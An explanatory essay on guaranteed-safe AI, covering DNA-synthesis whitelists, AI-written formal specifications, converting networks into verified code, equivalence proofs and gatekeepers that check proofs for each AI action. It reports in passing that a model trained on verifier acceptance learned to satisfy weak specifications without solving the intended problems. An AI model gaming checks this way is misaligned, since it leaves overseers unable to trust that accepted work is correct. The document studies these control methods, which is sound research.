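DNA synthesis machines became the test case for these arguments. Tegmark and Omohundro had suggested machines that provably cannot make dangerous DNA. Both critics took this to mean that a machine would have to prove that each sequence is harmless to people. Hatfield-Dodds said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson compared the task with a leading 2022 simulation, which covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to cause harm.

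Omohundro replied that the idea was much simpler. A biosafety board would draw up a whitelist of allowed sequences, and the property to prove would be:

for every sequence s, if the machine makes s, then s is on the list.

The whitelist requires no biology. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both Tegmark and Omohundro, also describe the harder version that the critics attack, in which an AI would verify for each sequence that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit. The critics' objections are strong against that proposal but don't affect the whitelist.

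The whitelist works because the people on the board judge what is harmful, and the proof only has to show that the whitelist is followed. But researchers can't make any new sequence until the board approves it. The board must also consider what someone could build by joining short approved pieces.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests a middle course. To show that a virus can't infect people, it may be enough to show that no pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells lets the virus in. This test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it would avoid simulating a whole body. Ammann acknowledges that even this test is beyond current abilities. It would also miss other dangers, such as a sequence that codes for a poison.

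### Narrow domains

Ammann's more general reply to the objections about world models is that a model doesn't have to be exact if it errs on the safe side. An engineer who can't predict the exact temperature inside a machine may still be able to show that it stays below 50 degrees. The specification can then list the states that the machine must never enter, without defining safety in general.

A backup controller can make the proof easier still. Suppose a simple, trusted controller can bring a power plant back to safety from any state in some region R. The verifier then only has to show that the AI's next couple of actions keep the plant inside R, rather than predict what the AI will do over a whole year. If the verifier can't show this, the backup takes over.

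Ammann expects this approach to suit electrical grids, supply chains and other systems that people understand well, but concedes that it isn't promising for making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open for a formal specification of safety. Defenders and critics disagree about biology and engineering, but neither side expects a proof that chatbots, the most common use of frontier models, are harmless.

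### Can AI write the specification?

Dalrymple and colleagues hope that better AI will make specifications easier to write. An AI could propose them, criticise them, or find cases where two candidate specifications give different answers. In tests from 2026, AI systems could often turn a clear request into a formal one, but not reliably.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, gave AI agents 581 problems from a programming contest site and asked for formal specifications instead of programs. They ran each specification on test cases, including inputs that contestants had designed to break faulty programs. The best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a specification that passed every test for 77.8 percent of the problems. Other frontier models did so for 51 to 58 percent.

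A specification can be too loose to rule out wrong answers. For example, a program might have to find the first place where 20 appears in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30. Counting from zero, the answer is 1. A specification that requires only a place containing 20 would also accept 3, so a verifier could certify a program that gives the wrong answer. Having another AI review the specifications isn't a reliable safeguard, since AI judges missed 26 percent of the failures that the tests caught.

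*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower score of 28 percent for the best model on 164 problems. But a specification passed only if an AI also proved that it accepted the correct answer in every test case. The best AI prover could do this for only 30 percent of the specifications that human experts wrote, so the low score mostly reflects the difficulty of the proofs.

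Specifications can also be too strict. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested whether AI-written specifications could help decide whether a program does what a plain-language request asked for. The best version of this approach averaged 27 percent on a measure where guessing scores 50, while a method without formal specifications averaged 79 percent. The approach scored low mainly because many correct programs failed when the specification was invalid, impossible to verify or unfaithful to the request. Rejecting a correct program wastes effort but doesn't certify anything dangerous.

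Translations into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, show a more worrying kind of mistake. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a tool that translates students' proof steps. Experts judged that it misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student's small error stopped the Lean version from compiling, so the tool corrected it without flagging the change. This would be a serious fault in a tool for writing safety rules, because people's first attempts are often flawed and they need to find out where.

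A statement that compiles may still mean the wrong thing. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent use Lean's error messages to fix its translations. Many more translations compiled, but nearly half of that gain came from statements that failed a test of meaning. Small details of the language can also cause errors. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0 (*Formal Conjectures*, 2026). A rule that "amount paid minus amount authorised equals zero" would then accept every underpayment.

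People can catch these mistakes if they read the result. According to *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), Meta announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, and Lean experts soon found errors in the translation. This checking is practical only if the specification is short. The proof can be millions of lines long, because a computer checks it, but people have to understand every line of the specification.

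Imperfect specifications can still be useful. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a test on hundreds of real bugs in large Java projects, in which conditions written by language models caught one bug in eight. Newer models will probably do better on all of these tasks.

But someone already knows the right answer for each of these tasks. The contest problem requires the first 20 in the list, and a test can check whether the specification matches. There is no such answer for what counts as "dangerous instructions". An AI could help by finding borderline cases, such as a historian's account of how miners once made gunpowder. People would still have to decide whether that account breaks the rule, and do the same for thousands of similar cases.

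### Properties worth proving

Several properties survive these objections and would be worth proving if verifiers could handle frontier models.

One property that could be proved is that a compressed or updated model behaves like the original. If no token's score changes by more than ε, the model's top choice stays the same wherever it led the runner-up by more than 2ε. Such a proof wouldn't show that the original was safe. But companies often compress a model before releasing it, and with this proof the results of safety tests on the original would carry over to the released version.

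A proof of non-interference would also be valuable for an assistant that handles medical records or passwords. It would show that one person's data can't affect another person's reply, and it would cover leaks that no tester had thought of. Proofs that a probe's alarm is stable would be useful too, as long as people remember that the alarm may be wrong.

Limits on actions are also easy to state when an AI issues commands to other software. A payment agent might be allowed to send money only to listed accounts and only up to a fixed amount. A grid controller might be forbidden to load a power line beyond its rating. Engineers already have the world model that the grid rule requires, and the payment rule doesn't require one.

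A rule about payments, formats or listed strings concerns one output at a time, so a small program can check each output before it takes effect, without any proof about the network. Non-interference is about how a network's behavior compares across many inputs, and agreement with an original model is about how two networks compare on the same input. Checking a single output can't establish either, so a proof about the network would add the most for these two properties.

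## Would verified frontier models remove the case for turning networks into code?

A verifier that worked on frontier models would remove the main reason for converting them to code, which is that they look too messy to verify. Some reasons would remain, because people can read code, verify it part by part and reuse the parts. But a verified network would keep all its abilities, whereas researchers have so far translated only very small networks, or parts of larger ones, into code.

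### The argument for code

Tegmark and Omohundro use the term "proof-carrying code" for software that comes with a proof of its own safety. Producing it involves discovering the necessary algorithms and knowledge, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. They would use neural networks for the discovery, because a network learns by following gradients, whereas a search for the best Python program has to choose among exponentially many candidates without a gradient. They argue that after training, a network is only one of many ways to organise a large parallel computation. They therefore expect verified software that replicates a network's functions to perform just as well.

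They describe two ways to get the code. A model could write down what it knows, or a second AI could study the first one's weights and reconstruct its algorithms. They worry that a model may need roughly human-level general intelligence to convert all its own knowledge into code, and they say some researchers think that level of intelligence would come too late to help with safety.

In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) is more hopeful and conjectures that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted grows with the network's intelligence. Cats can't write code, people can write down a modest fraction of what they know, and a superintelligent system might be able to write down much more. In Tegmark's analogy, if a scientist invents a new algorithm for flying a rocket to the space station, engineers ask for the algorithm as code and verify it rather than putting the scientist on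 board to steer.

The talk offers no measurements to support this conjecture. Even if it is true, the amount of knowledge that can't be exported could grow. Suppose one network contains 10 units of knowledge and 20 percent can be exported, while a later one contains 100 units and 50 percent can be exported. The exportable share has more than doubled, but the amount left in the network has grown from 8 units to 50.

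The argument for code rests on four premises:

- verifiers can't handle powerful networks
- they can handle code
- someone can write the specification
- enough of the network's ability survives the translation

If verifiers could handle frontier models, only the first premise would fail. Developers would no longer have to convert a network to code to get a proof, but they could still choose to. Better verifiers would not make the specification easier to write or the translation more complete.

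### How much ability survives translation?

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues, including Tegmark (2024), tested automatic translation into code on small networks. Their method, MIPS, uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and update a set of numbers, called the hidden state, after each item. MIPS first searches for the smallest network that performs a task perfectly, then simplifies its weights. Next, it looks for a pattern in the hidden states that would let it replace them with whole numbers or bits. Finally, it searches for a short formula for each update and writes the result as a Python program.

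For a network that adds two binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters. MIPS represented these as two bits, the current digit of the answer and the carry. It then found the update rules, which are those of ordinary column addition in binary. Each step uses the two input digits and the old carry. The new digit is 1 if an odd number of these three bits are 1, and the new carry is 1 if at least two are.

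MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks on short lists of numbers. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 when given examples of inputs and outputs. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo didn't, so translating a network into code can recover algorithms that a language model fails to write. But Michaud and colleagues included only tasks that their networks had learned perfectly, and MIPS still failed on nearly half of them, including finding the largest number so far in a list. The method also has trouble when a network stores information in continuous quantities instead of distinct clusters.

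These networks were tiny, with hidden states of 1 to 81 numbers. One step of the method also scales badly, because MIPS tries every possible way of matching clusters to combinations of bits. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to small transformers. RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The researchers proved that a transformer like GPT-2 can be translated exactly into a version of RASP if its normalisation steps can be replaced with linear ones. However, the exact program grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. The program for a four-layer model that finds the most common character in a string had 16,201,616 lines, of which three remained after the researchers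 removed everything that made little difference to the answers.

This worked for all eight of the algorithmic tasks, and 9 of the 14 artificial languages, on which a model could handle longer inputs than it had seen in training. It failed for every task and language on which the model couldn't do this. Even the successful translations were approximate. Huang and colleagues accepted a program if its predictions matched the network's on at least 90 percent of sampled inputs. They think it unlikely that a whole language model could be expressed as a simple program, though it might contain simple programs for particular tasks.

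Some parts of real language models do have short descriptions. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write Python programs that predict where each attention head will attend. When they replaced the attention patterns of a quarter of the heads with programs, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 16 percent in the best case. With 30 to 40 percent of heads replaced, scores on six multiple-choice tests hardly fell.

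These programs replace only the attention pattern. The model still uses its weights to compute the information that a head passes on and to run all its other layers. Some of the heads also contributed little to begin with. In TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, deleting up to about a quarter of the heads did no more damage than replacing them with programs.

The average match between programs and heads rose with model size, from 69 percent for GPT-2 small to 79 percent for Llama-3B. That loosely fits Tegmark's conjecture. But Hayes and colleagues picked the best program for each head from all those written for the same model, and the larger models had more than four times as many programs. A larger selection would improve the best match even if the heads were no simpler.

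In *Provably Safe AI*, an earlier talk with the same title, Tegmark (2023) suggests that a full translation may not be necessary. He predicts that most of the trillion or so parameters in a large language model will turn out to store facts, and that researchers will learn to separate these from a much smaller set of algorithms. The facts could go into a database, and only the algorithms would need proofs. A proof could then show that a medical program always looks up the right row in a table of doses, but not that the dose in that row is correct.

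### Can AI write verified code from a specification?

Developers can avoid translating a network's weights into code if a model can write a verified program directly. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether nine language models could write both the code and the proof from a formal specification. It included more than 2,000 tasks in each of three languages: Dafny, which has a built-in verifier; Rust, with a verifier called Verus; and Lean.

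| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% |
| Rust with Verus | 44% | 30.9% |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% |

In his 2025 talk, Tegmark quotes the first column, which combines the successes of all nine models. Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code.

AI systems have become much better at the proofs since then. In May 2026, proofs still looked like the main obstacle on *VeriContest*, a benchmark of about 1,000 programming-contest problems in Rust. The strongest model could write correct code for 97.5 percent of the problems but could prove only 13.8 percent of the programs correct (*VeriContest*, 2026). By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had proofs for all of them (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). They translated 1,007 programs and their specifications into Lean, which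 gave 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved every one. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

The two results aren't directly comparable, because the model in May had one attempt at each proof in Verus, while Opus 5.5 worked in Lean and could revise its proofs up to 40 times. But most of the Lean proofs passed at the first official check. In the benchmark's original Verus format, Opus 5.5 also proved 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs.

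Proofs about more complicated programs are still difficult. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) generated new statements about Rust programs, and their system proved 52.7 percent of a sample of 2,000, with a limit of 30 minutes per statement. The success rate on true statements may be higher, because they deliberately generated some false ones. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), a thesis that Tegmark supervised, reports weak results on a real cryptography library.

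A proof of correctness also doesn't guarantee that a program is fast enough to use. In *AxDafny* (2026), an AI system produced verified programs for 52 of 100 medium-difficulty contest problems. Of those 52, only 6 passed the contest's own tests, while 44 ran out of time and 2 ran out of memory. A specification can include a time limit, but someone has to write it in. Code that replaces a network may therefore be slower, even if a good program could in principle be just as fast.

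### Code can have a bad specification too

AI can now prove many short programs correct, so the quality of the specification matters more. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports that one method of generating code passed the verifier 99.1 percent of the time on a standard set of problems. But only 5.3 percent of the accepted programs included a formal statement of what their output should be, and 1.9 percent tied that statement to a separately defined specification. For the rest, the verifier checked properties such as whether the program would eventually stop, but not whether it gave the right answer.

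Adding a claim doesn't solve the problem if the claim is too loose, as in the earlier example of finding the first 20 in a list. Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own method, which always ties the proof to a separate specification, and 11 to 15 percent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

Models can also learn to exploit weak specifications. Tan trained a model by rewarding it whenever a verifier accepted its code. The acceptance rate rose from 2.2 to 58.1 percent, partly because the model learned to satisfy the specifications without solving the intended problems. After Tan removed the weak specifications and let the model revise its work, training raised the rate only from 9.7 to 31.1 percent.

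People who write specifications for benchmarks also make mistakes. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations from another language. *AlgoVeri* (2026) cites a report of errors in 10 percent of the specifications in Verina, another benchmark, even though they had been checked with tests.

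### Where code makes specification easier

Proving a property of a whole system is difficult for the same reason with code as with networks. For example, nobody can define "dangerous instructions" precisely enough for a proof, whether a network or a program writes the reply.

Code helps when a task divides into parts. A payment assistant, for example, might read a request, look up the account, check a limit and send the money. To show that it never sends more than the limit, a developer needs to prove only that the check is correct and that every payment goes through it. The part that reads the request can remain unverified, and could even be a neural network, because a misunderstood request still can't cause a payment above the limit.

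Each part needs its own specification, but people don't have to trust every specification. When a computer tries to prove that the parts together guarantee the rule about payments, a mistake in one part's specification may make the proof fail, but it can't make a false rule pass. People therefore need to read the overall rule and its assumptions about the outside world carefully.

Dividing a program also makes proofs easier to find. Tegmark and Omohundro compare finding one proof with finding two that are half as long. If finding a proof of length n means searching 2ⁿ candidates, two such proofs require 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ, and one of length 2n requires 2²ⁿ. For n = 20, the two shorter proofs require searching about 2 million candidates, and the longer one about a trillion.

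A developer who changes one function may need to replace only that function's proof, as long as the new version meets the same specification. A verified function can also go into a library for other programs to use. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), AI agents rewrote parts of 17 software projects that already had versions in Lean. They produced 92 faster replacements, each proven equivalent to the Lean code it replaced.

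A network is harder to divide in this way. The current specification language can refer to values in hidden layers, but someone first has to find out what those values mean. Retraining can also change all the weights at once, and then a proof about the old network no longer applies. If interpretability researchers could divide a network into parts with clear jobs, code would lose much of this advantage. They would also have done much of the work of translating the network into code.

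### Does the code have to match the network?

Developers might want to prove that a translated program does exactly what the original network did. If f is the network, p is the program and ε is the largest acceptable difference, the statement to prove is:

for all x in X, |p(x) − f(x)| ≤ ε.

Proving that the translation is faithful to the network is a form of neural network verification, because the network is part of the statement being proved. A sufficiently capable verifier could often prove the desired safety property about the network itself, with no translation. Developers who lack such a verifier can't prove that the translation is faithful.

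The hand-worked network y = 3ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(2x − 1) shows what an equivalence proof involves. For inputs between −1 and 1, the same function can be written as a short program:

- if x is at most 0, return 0
- if x is more than 0 and at most ½, return 3x
- otherwise, return 4 − 5x

Reading the program is enough to see that its output never falls below −1. But in this example, proving that the program matches the network takes more work than proving the safety property. A verifier has to work out which hidden units are on in each of the three ranges to get the correct formula for each, whereas splitting on one unit was enough to prove that the network's output stays above −1.5.

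Equivalence proofs exist only for small models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes how Hadad and colleagues used neural network verification to prove that a circuit extracted from a model agrees with the model over a continuous range of inputs. The paper notes that such methods are hard to scale to modern transformers.

Andric (2025) applied *BlockCert* to larger models, including one with 3 billion parameters, but got a much weaker guarantee. The method copies each block of a transformer separately and certifies how closely the copy's output matches the original's. The certificates cover only the prompts that Andric ran. The copies are technically code, but they contain the original weights in another format, so they are no easier to understand or verify. Andric also proved a theorem that would turn the errors of individual blocks into a bound on the whole model's error.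 However, it requires error limits that hold for every input, and nobody has these for a real language model.

Developers don't need an equivalence proof if the specification defines the right answer. Michaud and colleagues used Dafny to prove that their addition program correctly adds any two binary numbers. The proof doesn't involve the network, so it would still hold if the network sometimes made mistakes.

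Equivalence is also unnecessary if developers can prove the safety property and ordinary tests are enough for everything else. A developer could prove that a drone's control program keeps it out of forbidden airspace, then test how smoothly the drone flies. If the translation has lost some of the network's skill, the drone may fly badly, but it will still stay out of that airspace as long as the proof's model of the drone is accurate.

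Equivalence between the program and the network matters more when the network's behaviour is the only standard available. Nobody has a formal definition of a good translation from French, so a program that replaced a translation network would have to match the network's behaviour or pass a separate set of tests. Equivalence also matters if developers tested the original network for safety and want the results to apply to the program.

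### Checking each output instead

A gatekeeper is a small trusted program that sits between an AI and the outside world. The AI can use any method to choose an action, but it has to supply a proof that the action meets the specification. The gatekeeper checks the proof and lets the action take effect only if the proof is valid. This doesn't require a proof about the whole network or a translation of the network into code.

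Omohundro has conceded that verifying a transformer directly is unlikely to be practical, so he relies on gatekeepers. Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal already included this idea. They noted that even an AI that nobody understands can be required to prove that the actions it recommends are safe. Checking such a proof is much easier than finding it, and Tegmark says a proof checker can be as short as 300 lines of Python.

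The three approaches depend on different things:

| Requirement | Verify the network | Convert it to code | Use a gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone can write the specification | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A verifier can handle the network | Yes | No | No |
| The network's ability survives translation | No | Yes | No |
| The AI can prove each action safe | No | No | Yes |

A gatekeeper's task is easier than a network verifier's because it needs a proof about only one output at a time, not about every input in X. For a simple rule, such as a list of allowed accounts, it can check the output without a proof. A harder case might be a plan for switching power lines, where the AI has to prove that no line will overload at any demand within a given range.

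However, proving every action safe takes time. Opus 5.5 needed a median of 3.4 minutes for each theorem about a contest program. At that speed, an AI could prove a software update correct before installing it, but it couldn't steer a car. Proofs about individual actions may be much simpler than those theorems, but a controller that acts many times a second leaves little time to find them. For such a controller, it would be better to prove a control program correct once and then run it as often as necessary. The AI could write the program itself, and a gatekeeper could check the proof before installation. This produces verified code without turning the AI itself into code.

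A gatekeeper is only useful if it can't be bypassed. A DNA synthesis machine that checks sequences against an allowed list offers little protection if someone can disconnect the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want secure hardware that can erase its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering. A verified network or program would also need protection, because an attacker could replace it with an unverified one.

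Gatekeepers also can't enforce non-interference, because a single reply to Bob doesn't show whether it depends on Alice's bank balance. Ordinary access-control code could keep Alice's data away from the model whenever Bob is using it, and a verifier can check that code. But this doesn't work if the model needs both people's data for a legitimate task, such as arranging a payment between them. A proof about the network itself would then be valuable even with a gatekeeper.
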